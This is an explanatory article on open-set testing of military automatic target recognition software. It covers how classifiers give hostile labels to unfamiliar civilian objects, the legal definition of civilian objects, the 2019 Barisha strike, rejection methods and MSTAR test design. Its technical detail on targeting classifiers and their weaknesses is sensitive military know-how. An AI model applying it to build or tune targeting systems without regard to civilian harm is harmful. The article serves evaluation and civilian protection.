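# Testing target recognition on civilian objects it was never trained on

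## What is an open-set test, and why do civilian objects call for one?

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is software that assigns objects in sensor data, such as video, thermal or radar images, to target types. Neural networks trained on many labelled images of each type now do much of this work. The list of types is fixed at training, but in use the software also encounters objects of other types. In populated areas, most of these are civilian, such as farm machines, drilling trucks and improvised shelters. In an open-set test, testers show the software objects of types absent from its training data and count how often it labels one as a military target.

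Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme that began in 2017, is one case of such software in military use. Katrina Manson, a journalist who has written a history of the programme, told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the algorithms searched drone video for objects one frame at a time. They might detect an object in one frame and miss it in the next, so the markings flickered on the analysts' screens. The first versions also picked up so much that the analysts soon stopped using them. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, reports that more than half of the early detections were wrong. An open-set test isolates mistakes about objects the software was never trained on, which that overall figure does not separate from mistakes about familiar ones.

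### Closed-set and open-set classification

A target classifier takes in an image, or the part of an image where a detector has found something. For each class on its list, it computes a score meant to rise with the object's resemblance to that class's training images. It then picks the class with the highest score. If that score reaches a threshold that the developer or user set beforehand, the system accepts and displays the label.

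Suppose a closed-set classifier is trained on tanks, armoured carriers, cars and lorries, and the camera passes over a combine harvester. The classifier might give scores of 0.62 for armoured carrier, 0.21 for tank, 0.14 for lorry and 0.03 for car (the numbers are invented). It must assign every input to one of its training classes, so it returns "armoured carrier". Mahdavi and Carvalho (2021), in *A Survey on Open Set Recognition*, trace this behaviour to the assumption, in ordinary training and testing, that the objects in use will belong to the same classes as the objects in training. A developer who tests only on those four classes may find that the classifier gets every object right, and so would not discover that it mislabels the combine.

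An open-set classifier can also output "unknown". In Mahdavi and Carvalho's notation, the training data hold M classes, and a further Ω classes appear only in use. The classifier has to name objects from the first group and reject objects from the second, without having been trained on any of the second. The simplest way to do this is with the threshold. At 0.5, the classifier labels the combine an armoured carrier, but at 0.7 it rejects the combine as unknown. Mahdavi and Carvalho also point out that a known object can fall below the threshold if it looks slightly different from its training images. The higher setting may therefore reject a real tank under camouflage netting.

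Long before anyone spoke of open sets, engineers built classifiers with a reject option to handle ambiguity between known classes. These classifiers withhold a label when, for example, a blurred vehicle could be either a car or a lorry. An unfamiliar object belongs to none of the known classes, but it may not look ambiguous to the classifier. Mahdavi and Carvalho explain that a classifier can label an object with high confidence even when the object is far from all its training data.

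ATR engineers use the word "confuser" for a non-target that may be mistaken for a target, and they distinguish confusers by their place in training. An in-library confuser is one that the developer showed to the classifier as a thing to reject. An out-of-library confuser is one that the testers kept for the test alone. If the developer in the example had worried about tractors and added tractor images marked for rejection, the classifier's experience would look like this:

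| Object | Place in training | Right output | Unfamiliar? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | Target class | "Tank" | No |
| Car | Civilian class | "Car" | No |
| Tractor | In-library confuser | "Unknown" | No |
| Combine harvester | None (out-of-library confuser) | "Unknown" | Yes |

Correctly rejecting a tractor is weak evidence that the classifier will reject a combine, because it was trained to reject tractors but not combines. An object counts as new only if its type was absent from the training data. A new photograph of a tractor model from the training data still shows a known object, however different the field or the weather.

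### Why civilian objects are the hard case

The law of armed conflict defines civilian objects by exclusion. Article 52 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, as printed in *Article 52. General protection of civilian objects* (2022), describes them as "all objects which are not military objectives". Under its second paragraph, a military objective must meet two conditions. It must make an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and its total or partial destruction, capture or neutralisation must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances of the time. A tank meets the first condition by its nature. A bridge may meet it by its location, and a school by its use if troops have moved in.

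Civilian objects "cannot be positively defined", write the international lawyers Sassòli and Cameron (2006) in *The Protection of Civilian Objects*. They see an advantage in the negative definition, which makes clear that the great majority of things in the world may not be attacked. Earlier rules and proposals used lists. The Hague Regulations of 1907 listed religious, cultural, medical and scientific institutions for protection. In 1923 a commission of jurists instead listed what aircraft might bomb: military forces, works and depots, important arms factories, and transport lines in military use. Their draft never became a treaty. In 1956 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposed rules with a list of military objectives in an annex. The Protocol of 1977 has a general definition of military objectives instead.

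A classifier works from a list. A developer can try to list every armoured vehicle that an opposing army fields, because armies buy a limited number of models and keep them for decades, but nobody can list everything else. Adding combine harvesters to the training data still leaves out drilling trucks, grain dryers and shelters made of shipping pallets. A single class called "civilian" does not solve the problem, because its members share no shape, size, material or heat signature. They are grouped together only because they are not military objectives, so even thousands of examples do not guarantee that the next object will resemble any of them. Whether a finite sample can represent an unlimited range of objects is a separate statistical problem.

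The third paragraph of Article 52 also contains a rule for cases of doubt. It applies only to objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as places of worship, dwellings and schools. If there is doubt whether such an object is being used to make an effective contribution to military action, the attacker must presume that it is not. The presumption settles doubts about how an object is being used, and evidence of military use can overturn it. It does not cover objects whose ordinary purpose is military, such as tanks.

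The rule also depends on somebody having recognised the object. A soldier who sees a combine harvester and wonders whether a militia is using it to move mortars must presume, without further evidence, that it is not. But if a recognition system labels the same machine "armoured carrier", a soldier who believes the label has no doubt about its use to resolve, because an armoured carrier is military by nature. The attacker still has a separate duty to verify the target, but the presumption may never apply. This is a reason to measure hostile labels on unfamiliar objects separately from other mistakes.

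### What the test estimates

The quantity behind an open-set test of this kind is a conditional probability. Let H be the set of hostile labels, meaning the output classes that mark an object as a military target; in the example these are "tank" and "armoured carrier". Let t be the threshold. The test estimates

P(the highest-scoring class is in H and its score is at least t, given that the object is civilian and unfamiliar).

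The test estimates the hostile-label rate, which is the share of unfamiliar civilian objects in the test that receive a hostile label at threshold t. Labelling a combine harvester "lorry" is a mistake, since the right output was "unknown", but it does not add to this rate. At a threshold of 0.7, the combine from the example does not add to it either. A classifier's rate therefore depends on the threshold, and is hard to interpret if the threshold isn't reported.

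The hostile-label rate is the chance that an unfamiliar civilian object gets a hostile label. It is easily confused with the chance that an object with a hostile label is civilian, which also depends on what is on the ground in a given place. Suppose the hostile-label rate is 1 per cent, and a drone passes over 5,000 unfamiliar civilian objects and 20 tanks. The classifier will put a hostile label on about 50 of the civilian objects and at most 20 tanks. Most of the hostile labels are then false, although the rate is only 1 per cent. Finding out how many civilian objects and tanks are in a given place requires a survey of the area.

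The rate also doesn't predict how many civilian objects a force will attack, because people or other systems act on the labels. Analysts who spend a long time on each detection will catch some of the false ones. Kraus repeats an officer's account, from Manson's book, of agreeing with the algorithm's conclusions one after another: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Reviewers working at that pace are likely to miss more of the classifier's errors.

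### Errors of appearance and errors of legal status

Testers take the right answer for each object in the test from the object's type. If the classifier calls a combine harvester an armoured carrier, it makes an error of appearance, which anyone who knows farm machinery can confirm from a good photograph. An error of legal status is a mistake about whether an object is a military objective, and a photograph may not settle that. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law explains that an object's civilian or military character depends on its effect on the course of the conflict, and that an attack is unlawful if the object has already gone out of military use. A lorry that carries ammunition on Monday and hay on Tuesday can change its status while looking the same, and "lorry" is the correct label on both days. Similarly, a farmer may buy an old army lorry, and a classifier that labels it as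 a military vehicle has recognised the type correctly even though the lorry is now used on a farm.

Open-set tests use "civilian object" in a restricted sense, to mean an object of a type that normally serves civilian purposes. The testers assume that the particular object in the picture was doing so.

A US strike near the Syrian village of Barisha on the night of 26 October 2019 illustrates the limit. American special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, while three men were travelling in a van on a nearby road. Helicopter fire killed two of them, the cousins Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. The third, Barakat Ahmad Barakat, lost his right hand and later part of the arm. He says they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press.

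Seven years later, Shabibi (2026) described the software's role in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, an investigation for The Intercept and the monitoring group Airwars. Most American surveillance was aimed at the compound. Maven's software "detected a vehicle" that human observers had missed, and the ground commander then called in the attack. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), the version on the Airwars site, credits Manson's book with first revealing Maven's role in the raid. The reported output, "a vehicle", is correct for a van, and the account of the strike mentions no hostile label.

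People made the decisions that followed. The fullest account is NPR's *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023), based on a redacted copy of the military's assessment that the American public broadcaster obtained. Troops saw the van approach an intersection where US forces had engaged combatants moments earlier. It turned towards the compound, with ground troops about 344 metres ahead, and drove on for 165 metres before anyone tried to stop it. An aircraft then fired warning shots 15 to 20 metres in front of the van, and the forces hit the van as it kept moving. NPR estimated that the driver had two or three seconds to react, even at 15 miles an hour. When the men ran from the van, the forces fired on them again. NPR's account of the assessment does not mention software, so the public evidence for Maven's part comes from Manson's reporting.

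The US military denies that it harmed civilians. In NPR's *Pentagon Says 2 Men Killed In Baghdadi Raid Were Combatants* (2020), a spokesman for US Central Command said that the van had accelerated towards the helicopter after the warning shots, and that the men had then run towards the compound without raising their hands, which the forces took as a sign of hostile intent. The military classified the men as enemy combatants, though it acknowledged that they had not opened fire and that it had found no evidence of weapons. It also faulted the photographs of the burnt-out van for lacking metadata, the embedded record of time and place. Just Security's *Baghdadi Raid Documents Suggest New US Standards for Assessing Civilian Harm* points out that most social media platforms strip metadata from every image. Central Command later opened a second review and promised a "final determination" of the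 men's status, according to NPR's *The Pentagon is reinvestigating if troops killed civilians* (2024). Shabibi reports that the results never came out.

Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian casualties, told NPR that he would call the strike a misidentification, in which forces see a vehicle and wrongly believe it is a threat. If so, they misjudged who the men were and what they intended, which falls under the legal rules on persons as well as those on objects. Nobody disputes that the object was a van. Testers could show the software a hundred such vans, get "vehicle" each time, and correctly record a hostile-label rate of zero. Yet the detection may have mattered a great deal, since by Shabibi's account the software detected a van that everyone watching had overlooked.

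## Why does a classifier give a hostile label to an object it has never seen?

A neural network labels an object by the patterns that object shares with the training images. If the network learned to associate tracks and long tubes with tanks, it may give a high tank score to a combine harvester with rubber tracks and a long unloading tube. Parts that no training class has, such as the combine's cutting head, may do little to lower that score. Most methods of rejecting unfamiliar objects rely on the same learned patterns, so they tend to work on objects that look unlike any target but fail on those that resemble one.

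### From features to a score

The network first converts an image into a list of numbers called features. Each feature measures how strongly the image shows some pattern that helped separate the classes in training. A real feature often responds to a mixture of patterns, but it is simpler to describe one as a feature for tracks or for gun barrels.

The last layer of the network then computes one number for each class, the logit. If z₁, z₂ and so on are the features, the logit of class k is

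ℓₖ = wₖ₁z₁ + wₖ₂z₂ + …

The weights w come from training. A positive weight makes the feature count as evidence for the class, and a negative weight makes it count against. A formula called softmax turns the logits into scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1:

pₖ = exp(ℓₖ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ), where the sum runs over all the known classes.

Suppose a classifier trained only on tanks, armoured carriers and lorries produces logits of 4, 3 and 1 for a combine harvester. Their exponentials are 54.6, 20.1 and 2.7, which add up to 77.4, so the softmax scores are about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. If a real tank produces logits of 14, 13 and 11, each exponential is about 22,000 times larger, but so is their sum. The scores are therefore the same, even though the combine gave far less evidence for every class, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

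A tank score of 0.71 is closer to the probability that the object is a tank, assuming it must be a tank, a carrier or a lorry, than to the probability without that assumption. Ordinary training does not correct this assumption, because every training image does belong to one of the three classes, and the usual training penalty, −log p for the right class, depends only on the softmax scores.

### Regions without an outer edge

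Each image is a point in a space with one dimension per feature. The classifier divides this space into one region per class, according to which logit is largest. The training images fill only small parts of these regions, but the regions cover the whole space. Mahdavi and Carvalho describe this as giving labels from a closed list to an unlimited area.

Confidence can even increase with distance from the training images. If every feature of the combine were three times as strong, its logits would be 12, 9 and 3, and the softmax score for "tank" would rise from 0.71 to 0.95. Mahdavi and Carvalho give a similar example for the support vector machine, an older classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary. One trained on bicycles and aeroplanes will label, with high confidence, any unfamiliar object far on the aeroplane side of the boundary as an aeroplane.

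The first formal definition of open-set recognition, which Mahdavi and Carvalho trace to Scheirer and colleagues, measures this problem as open-space risk:

R = ∫_O fₖ(x) dx / ∫_S fₖ(x) dx

Here fₖ(x) is positive where the classifier recognises class k, O is the space far from the training images, and S is all the space labelled k. The risk is the share of a class's region that lies far from its training data. A good open-set classifier keeps this risk and its ordinary errors low. Bendale and Boult, in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015), concluded that a threshold on softmax scores helps somewhat but does not make a deep network meet the definition.

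But real photographs of unfamiliar objects seldom end up far out in feature space. In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) collected evidence that these photographs cluster near the middle, where most features are weak. They trained a network on six of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. An image from a known class activated about ten features above a fixed level, while an image from an unfamiliar class activated only about six.

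Dietterich and Guyer argue from this that networks detect the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. To test the idea, they blurred the main object in each photograph and recorded which features changed, so they could identify the ones the network used to recognise the object. Across 857 images from unfamiliar classes, almost all the variation in how novel the images appeared came from features that normally support a known class and were now weaker or stronger than usual. On this account, a combine's cutting head counts against "tank" only if it activates a feature with a negative weight for tanks. Otherwise the network does not register the cutting head as unfamiliar, and the label depends on the tracks and the tube.

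### Tracks, tubes and boxes

Many civilian objects have features that a classifier could have learned to associate with targets. An excavator has tracks, a body that rotates like a turret, and a long boom. A drilling truck carries its mast folded along a heavy chassis, much as a missile launcher carries its tube. A shelter made of pallets and tarpaulin is a box with soft edges, like a vehicle under a camouflage net, even though it has no wheels or tracks.

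The weight a classifier gives each feature depends on the other classes in the training data. If tanks and carriers are the only tracked vehicles in that data, tracks separate them perfectly from lorries, and the network will probably learn to treat tracks as strong evidence for a hostile class. Adding tracked excavators to the training data would make tracks weaker evidence.

*From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition* (Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2024) calls this kind of mistake the "familiarity trap": classifiers tend to mistake new classes for very similar known ones, and with high confidence. *Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2021) measured the effect with bird species, sorting unfamiliar species by how many visible traits, such as bill shape, they shared with species in the training data. It used AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen known object scores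 as more familiar than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUROC was 0.88 for the less similar species and 0.79 for the more similar ones.

Distance removes many of the details that distinguish a civilian machine from a target. The thermal camera used for one public US Army data set has 640 pixels across a 3.4-degree field of view, according to *Simultaneous Classification of Objects with Unknown Rejection (SCOUR) Using Infra-Red Sensor Imagery* (Cuellar, Brignac and colleagues, 2025). At that resolution, a vehicle 7 metres long covers about 75 pixels at 1 kilometre and about 15 at 5 kilometres. A tube 20 centimetres thick covers about two pixels at 1 kilometre and less than half a pixel at 5, where a grain pipe can no longer be told from a gun barrel by its outline. *Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition* (Safaei, VS and colleagues, 2022), which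 used images from the same collection, found that common methods for rejecting unknown objects did reasonably well up to 1 kilometre and worse beyond it, as it was hard to train the network to learn features that separate even the known vehicles from one another.

The type of sensor also matters. A thermal image shows differences in heat, so paint, lettering and most surface detail disappear. The hot engine, exhaust and warm running gear remain, and a tractor has all of these. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds an image from the echoes that a moving sensor receives. Metal edges and corners appear as bright spots, usually with a dark shadow behind the object. The pattern of spots changes with the viewing angle. The shadow gives some idea of the object's height and outline, but it gets shorter when the radar looks down more steeply.

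### Thresholds on the classifier's own scores

A threshold on the largest softmax score catches objects that resemble two known classes about equally, but it misses objects that resemble one class more than the others, even if the resemblance is weak. In the example with the combine and the tank, no threshold separates the two. Both pass at 0.7 and fail at 0.8.

Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, found signs of this weakness in a study of 56 networks. They measured how well the softmax score separated unfamiliar images from known ones. The AUROC was 0.91 when the network had labelled the known images correctly, but 0.68 when it had labelled them wrongly. A low softmax score is thus largely a sign that the network may be making a mistake, and an unfamiliar object is only one possible reason.

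Vaze and colleagues recommended applying a threshold to the largest logit because softmax removes much of the information about how strong the features are. At a threshold of 10, the classifier accepts the tank, whose largest logit is 14, and rejects the combine, whose largest logit is only 4.

The example somewhat exaggerates the difference. In the networks that Dietterich and Guyer trained, each feature's weights added up to almost zero across the classes, so a feature that raised one logit lowered others. Evidence therefore rarely raised all the logits together, and softmax lost information mainly at the top of its scale. For example, logits of 6, −2 and −4 give a softmax score of 0.9996, and logits of 12, −4 and −8 give 0.9999999. A threshold on the largest logit easily separates these two cases, but a threshold on softmax hardly can. In Dietterich and Guyer's tests, the largest logit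 did slightly better than softmax on all five sets of images. On one set, its AUROC was 0.76, against 0.73 for softmax.

A test that rejects images with a low largest logit should catch objects that show few features of any target, perhaps a grain dryer or a stack of pallets, but miss a tracked excavator, which shows many. It also rejects real targets that are partly hidden. When Dietterich and Guyer blurred the known objects in their photographs to imitate an obstruction, the AUROC fell from 0.67 to 0.54. If an image contains both a tank and a tractor, the tank's features keep the largest logit high despite the tractor, so Dietterich and Guyer suggest detecting the objects first and scoring each one separately.

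### Distance from the known classes

Bendale and Boult's OpenMax adds an "unknown" class to a network after training. For each known class, it stores the network's average response to correctly classified training images. It then fits a distribution from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, to the distances of the images farthest from that average. For a new object, OpenMax uses these distributions to give each top-scoring class a weight ωₖ between 0 and 1, which is small if the object lies unusually far from that class. It reduces each logit to ωₖℓₖ, assigns the total amount removed to "unknown", and applies softmax again.

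Suppose the combine's weights are 0.5 for tank, 0.6 for carrier and 1 for lorry. Its logits of 4, 3 and 1 become 2, 1.8 and 1, and "unknown" receives 3.2. The softmax scores are then 0.60 for "unknown" and 0.18 for "tank", so OpenMax rejects the combine. The method will probably reject objects that lie further from a class's average than almost any training image of that class, but miss objects within the normal spread, which is wide if the training images show tanks at many ranges and angles.

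The Mahalanobis method also measures distance to the average of each class, but it adjusts for how much the features normally vary. The squared distance from an object with features z to class k is

d² = (z − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μₖ)

where μₖ is the average of the class and Σ, the covariance matrix, records how the features vary, alone and together. With a single feature this is simply (z − μ)²/σ², so a deviation counts for less in a feature that varies a lot anyway. The method rejects an object if its distance to the nearest class is too large. It should catch odd combinations, such as strong tracks together with a large glass cab, even when the logit for "tank" is high. It can't catch an object whose unusual parts activate no feature, because then the point z doesn't move.

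Dietterich and Guyer found Mahalanobis distance very weak, with an AUROC of 0.60 on CIFAR-10 compared with 0.88 for the largest logit. They blame the shared covariance matrix, which gives a feature the same weight for every class, even those it doesn't help to recognise. Later variants have done better. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) ranks a modified version, relative Mahalanobis distance, among the strongest distance-based methods on a standard benchmark, along with the nearest-neighbour method.

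The nearest-neighbour method compares an object with individual training images instead of class averages. It scales every feature vector to length 1, then measures the distance to the closest training image, or to the k-th closest. Because scaling removes the overall strength of the features, the method detects unusual mixtures of features but misses weak versions of a familiar one.

A known target under new conditions can also look distant from the training images. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, trained networks on simulated radar images of ten vehicle types with heavy artificial noise. They set a nearest-neighbour threshold to reject about 1 per cent of these noisy images. The same threshold rejected between 48 and 92 per cent of the clean simulated images, depending on the network, although the networks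 still labelled most of the clean images correctly. A user whose system rejects that many real targets will probably loosen the threshold, and the system will then accept more civilian objects as targets.

### Training a network to reject

Safaei and colleagues, at Johns Hopkins University and the US Army Research Laboratory, added one small binary classifier for each known class. Each gives a score s between 0 and 1 for whether the object belongs to its class, and the scores don't have to add up to 1, so all of them can be low at once. The ordinary classifier first picks a label, and the system keeps it only if the binary score for that class is above a threshold, which they set at 0.9. For a training image of class c, the penalty is

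−log s_c − log(1 − s_j)

where j is the wrong class with the highest score. Training each binary classifier against all the other classes would give it far more negative examples than positive ones and bias it towards "no".

This should catch the combine if it merely looks more like a carrier than like a tank or a lorry. But the binary classifier for carriers was trained with only tanks, lorries and the other known vehicles as negative examples, so it may accept any civilian object that has whatever features distinguish a carrier from them.

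Cuellar and colleagues use a second network instead. It is trained on the same known images but with a different training penalty, and produces its own score for each class. They standardise these scores by subtracting the class average and dividing by the standard deviation, multiply them by the softmax scores, and apply a threshold to the largest product. This should catch objects that the two networks score differently. If both networks have learned to label anything with tracks as a tank, the method will miss a tracked excavator.

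Objectosphere loss, by contrast, requires examples of things to reject. Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio (2025), in *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection*, applied it to radar images with ten target types, three types of in-library confuser, and further types that they kept for the test. The method uses the magnitude of the features, ‖z‖, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. The penalties in training are

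for a target: −log p_c + λ·max(ξ − ‖z‖, 0)²

for an in-library confuser: −(1/C) Σₖ log pₖ + λ·‖z‖²

where p_c is the softmax score of the right class, C is the number of target classes, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The first line pushes the magnitude of targets above a margin ξ, which Flynn and colleagues set at 50. The second line pushes confusers towards zero magnitude and equal scores for all classes. In use, the system rejects any object whose magnitude is below a threshold. It should catch objects that share features with the in-library confusers, so tractors in training may help with combines. It has no such help with a drilling truck if none of the confusers had a mast.

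Training a classifier on confusers that closely resemble targets can make it miss real targets. Van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues (2026), in *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition*, trained networks to read handwritten digits, using characters that look like 1 or 9 as confusers. Objectosphere and a related method pulled the features of real 1s towards zero along with those of the look-alikes. The networks then accepted and correctly labelled only 58 to 89 per cent of the 1s, depending on the variant, compared with more than 96 per cent of the digits that had no look-alikes. Training on excavators as confusers could make a classifier miss tanks in the same way.

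Van den Bergh and colleagues avoided this "magnitude collapse" by giving the network one extra output class for all the confusers. An image needs strong features to score highly on that class, so training doesn't push the network to shrink them. Dietterich and Guyer instead gave each extra class its own label. They trained one network on 10 known classes and another on the same 10 plus 80 others, which they ignored when scoring. The AUROC on a further 10 unfamiliar classes rose from 0.76 to 0.89, probably because telling 90 classes apart takes more specialised features than telling 10 apart. For target recognition, this suggests training on many separately labelled civilian machines, even if the system never displays those labels.

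Ensembles combine several networks that start from different random weights. Flynn and colleagues trained 25, averaged their logits before applying softmax, and averaged their feature magnitudes for the rejection threshold. Other ensembles reject an object when the networks' scores differ too much from their average. Both kinds should catch objects whose label depends on chance differences in how one network was trained, but miss objects with features that every network learned to associate with a target, as they probably all would with tracks. For this reason, Dietterich and Guyer expect only modest gains from ensembles. In Flynn and colleagues' tests, averaging improved rejection when the training data included some real radar images, but made it slightly worse when all the training images were simulated.

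### How the methods now compare

None of these methods is reliable on ordinary photographs. *TriScore* (2026) compares many of them on four small sets of images, at a threshold that accepts 95 per cent of known images. On average, the largest softmax score and the largest logit each accepted 51 per cent of the unfamiliar images, and the nearest-neighbour method accepted 49 per cent. One set consists of handwritten digits, which are easy to reject. On the other three, the softmax method accepted between 55 and 70 per cent. These figures include every accepted image, whatever its label, so the share with a hostile label in a comparable military test could be lower.

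The ranking of rejection methods depends on how developers train the network. Krumpl and colleagues tried 21 methods on each of 56 networks, which shared an architecture and training images but differed in training technique. The best method on average, SCALE, adjusts the strength of the features before scoring. It did very well on networks with standard training and much less well on some of the others. GRAM, which compares correlations between features at several layers, came second and was more consistent. Softmax thresholds ranked low. The pairing of network and method explained 21 per cent of the variation in AUROC, more than either did alone, so a developer who changes the training should test the rejection method again.

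The best method for detecting unfamiliar objects also depends on how similar they are to the known ones. Lang and colleagues compared softmax and logit scores, ensemble disagreement and nearest-neighbour distance on thousands of animal and plant species. Scores based on softmax or logits did best for species closely related to the training species. That is some reason to prefer these scores for civilian machines that resemble targets, although the resemblance also raises them.

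Small tests can also mislead. In experiments by van den Bergh and colleagues, methods that train with confusers raised a combined score for classification and rejection by up to 5.9 percentage points when there were only four known classes. On large image sets where the confusers resembled known classes, Objectosphere scored lower than ordinary training. A network with the extra class did better at both scales. It gained up to 8.3 points on the hardest large set when combined with PostMax, a scoring method that accounts for feature magnitude. Public data sets of military vehicles have only about ten types, so they are more like the small tests.

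### Does a more accurate classifier reject better?

Vaze and colleagues made the best-known case that more accurate classifiers are also better at rejecting unfamiliar objects. If that were so, developers could improve accuracy on known targets and expect fewer hostile labels on civilian objects. Across three training methods and several standard sets of images, they found a correlation of 0.95 between accuracy on known classes and AUROC on unfamiliar ones. With different network designs on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the correlation was 0.88 for unfamiliar classes similar to the known ones and 0.63 for less similar ones. They also trained an ordinary classifier for longer, with more varied images and softer labels. On one set of images, this raised its AUROC with a softmax threshold from 0.58 to 0.83, about as good as the specialised methods of the time.

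Vaze and colleagues base their explanation on calibration. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, 70 per cent of the labels it gives with a score of 0.7 are correct. They reason that more accurate networks should be better calibrated, so their low scores should be a better sign of an unfamiliar object. But calibration in this sense concerns only objects from the known classes. A network could be perfectly calibrated on tanks, carriers and lorries and still give a combine harvester a score of 0.99 for "tank".

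Later results are less favourable. Wang and colleagues, in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024), suggest that the correlation between accuracy and rejection may not hold when the unfamiliar images come from a different collection. Krumpl and colleagues found that rejection improved with accuracy only up to the level of a network with standard training, which labels about 76 per cent of ImageNet images correctly. Above that level, rejection declined slightly, with a correlation of about −0.08, so accuracy barely predicts rejection among well-trained networks. They attribute the decline to techniques such as MixUp, which blends pairs of training images. These techniques raise accuracy but compress the features, so known and unfamiliar images overlap more. They also think earlier studies missed the pattern because those studies varied the network design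 at the same time and tried few rejection methods.

Errors in the training labels also weaken the link between a classifier's accuracy and its ability to reject unfamiliar images. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) compares training methods designed to cope with wrong labels. With half of the labels corrupted, several methods reached similar accuracy but differed widely in how well they rejected unfamiliar images.

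Cuellar and colleagues found the same problem when they compared two network designs. On photographs, with animals as the known classes and vehicles as the unfamiliar ones, the larger network had higher accuracy (92 per cent against 88) but a lower AUROC (0.83 against 0.87). On thermal images of military and civilian vehicles, the larger network was again slightly more accurate but worse at rejecting unfamiliar objects.

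## How do evaluators choose the unfamiliar objects?

A classifier will probably give fewer hostile labels to a hundred haystacks than to a hundred tracked excavators, so the hostile-label rate depends on the test objects as well as the classifier. Testers can hold out classes from an existing data set, collect objects they expect to be confusing, sample what is present in the area of use, or search for objects on which the classifier fails. Only sampling from the area of use leads directly to a rate for a real place, but the other methods are better at exposing particular weaknesses.

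### Holding out classes

The easiest method is to remove some classes from the training data and use them as the unfamiliar objects, which requires no new images. The same sensor usually recorded all the classes under similar conditions, so a difference in scores probably comes from the objects themselves. Testers can also repeat the test with other classes held out to see how much the result depends on which classes they removed.

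Much of the published radar research uses images from MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), a 1990s US programme that the Air Force managed for the defence research agency DARPA. The Air Force Research Laboratory's 2003 list, *Publications involving the MSTAR Public Release Data*, includes about 150 papers. The public images show eight types of combat vehicle, an army lorry, a bulldozer and a metal test object.

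A class held out from such a collection is usually military too. Suppose the testers hold out the BTR-70, a wheeled armoured carrier, and the classifier labels it as the similar BTR-60. The classifier has failed to reject an unfamiliar object, but the object is still a military vehicle. A test like this shows how well the classifier rejects unfamiliar types in general, but it reveals little about how the classifier handles civilian objects such as combine harvesters.

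The bulldozer, a Caterpillar D7, is closer to a civilian machine, but its role varies between tests. The standard benchmark has ten known classes, and *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026) lists both the D7 and the lorry, a Soviet ZIL-131, among them. *New SAR target recognition based on YOLO* (2021) counts the D7 as one of "ten military vehicle targets". Other tests use both vehicles as confusers. Testers therefore have to check which classes a particular classifier was trained on and decide in advance which of its labels count as hostile.

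### How the MSTAR programme designed its evaluations

At the start of the programme, Ross, Westerkamp and colleagues (1995), in *Feature and Extractor Evaluation Concepts for Automatic Target Recognition (ATR)*, proposed that one team develop the algorithms and another evaluate them. Contractors would test their own software, and the government would evaluate it independently. The evaluation team might only spot-check routine matters, but it would step in where results conflicted or a test especially needed independence. Ross and Mossing (1999), in *MSTAR evaluation methodology*, reviewed three years of regular independent evaluations and counted a better understanding of independence among the programme's results.

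In an open-set test, independence from the developer matters most in the choice of objects. A developer who knows that the test includes a bulldozer can add bulldozers to the training data, or adjust the threshold until the classifier rejects it. The bulldozer is then an in-library confuser instead of an unfamiliar object. Testers can prevent this by keeping the list of objects secret until the developer has handed over a finished classifier with a fixed threshold.

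The programme also tested under "extended operating conditions", which differ substantially from those in training. They include steeper viewing angles, other versions of a vehicle, turned turrets, and added fuel barrels or reactive armour. Under the standard conditions, the radar points down at 17 degrees for the training images and 15 degrees for the test images, so the two sets look much alike. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) reports that accuracy under standard conditions has been near 99 per cent for several years.

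In the public data, these variations apply almost entirely to the targets. The radar recorded eleven individual tanks of the T-72 family, but only one bulldozer, in its ordinary state. The 573 images of that bulldozer show it from all sides at the two standard angles. Evaluators can't use them to test whether a classifier would also reject another bulldozer model, or the same model carrying different equipment.

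Published tests with MSTAR data or models have used few vehicles as confusers. *The Automatic Target-Recognition System in SAIP* (Novak, Owirka and colleagues, 1997) trained a classifier on ten military vehicles and kept two others, the Humvee and the M35 army lorry, for the test. *Effects of TEL Confusers on Operator Target Acquisition Performance with SAR Imagery* (See, Schneider and Kuperman, 1998) used the M-548, a tracked cargo carrier. *The Adaptive SAR ATR problem set (AdaptSAPS)*, by Wise, Fitzgerald and Ross (2003), provided ready-made test cases with the D7, the ZIL-131 and SLICY, the metal test object. In the hardest of these cases, 30 per cent of the images show confusers. Ramamoorthy and Casasent (2004) took what they called "2 standard confusers" from earlier work and added two more.

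| Object | Confuser in | Known class in |
|---|---|---|
| Humvee | Novak and colleagues | – |
| M35 lorry | Novak and colleagues | SAMPLE, a later US radar data set |
| M-548 cargo carrier | See and colleagues | Novak and colleagues; SAMPLE |
| D7 bulldozer | Wise and colleagues | Standard ten-class benchmark |
| ZIL-131 lorry | Wise and colleagues | Standard ten-class benchmark |
| SLICY test object | Wise and colleagues | – |

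Builders and armies both use the D7. The other five objects are military vehicles and a piece of test equipment. Results on these objects show whether a classifier can reject an unfamiliar vehicle, but the objects include few of the kinds of machines and structures found in a populated area.

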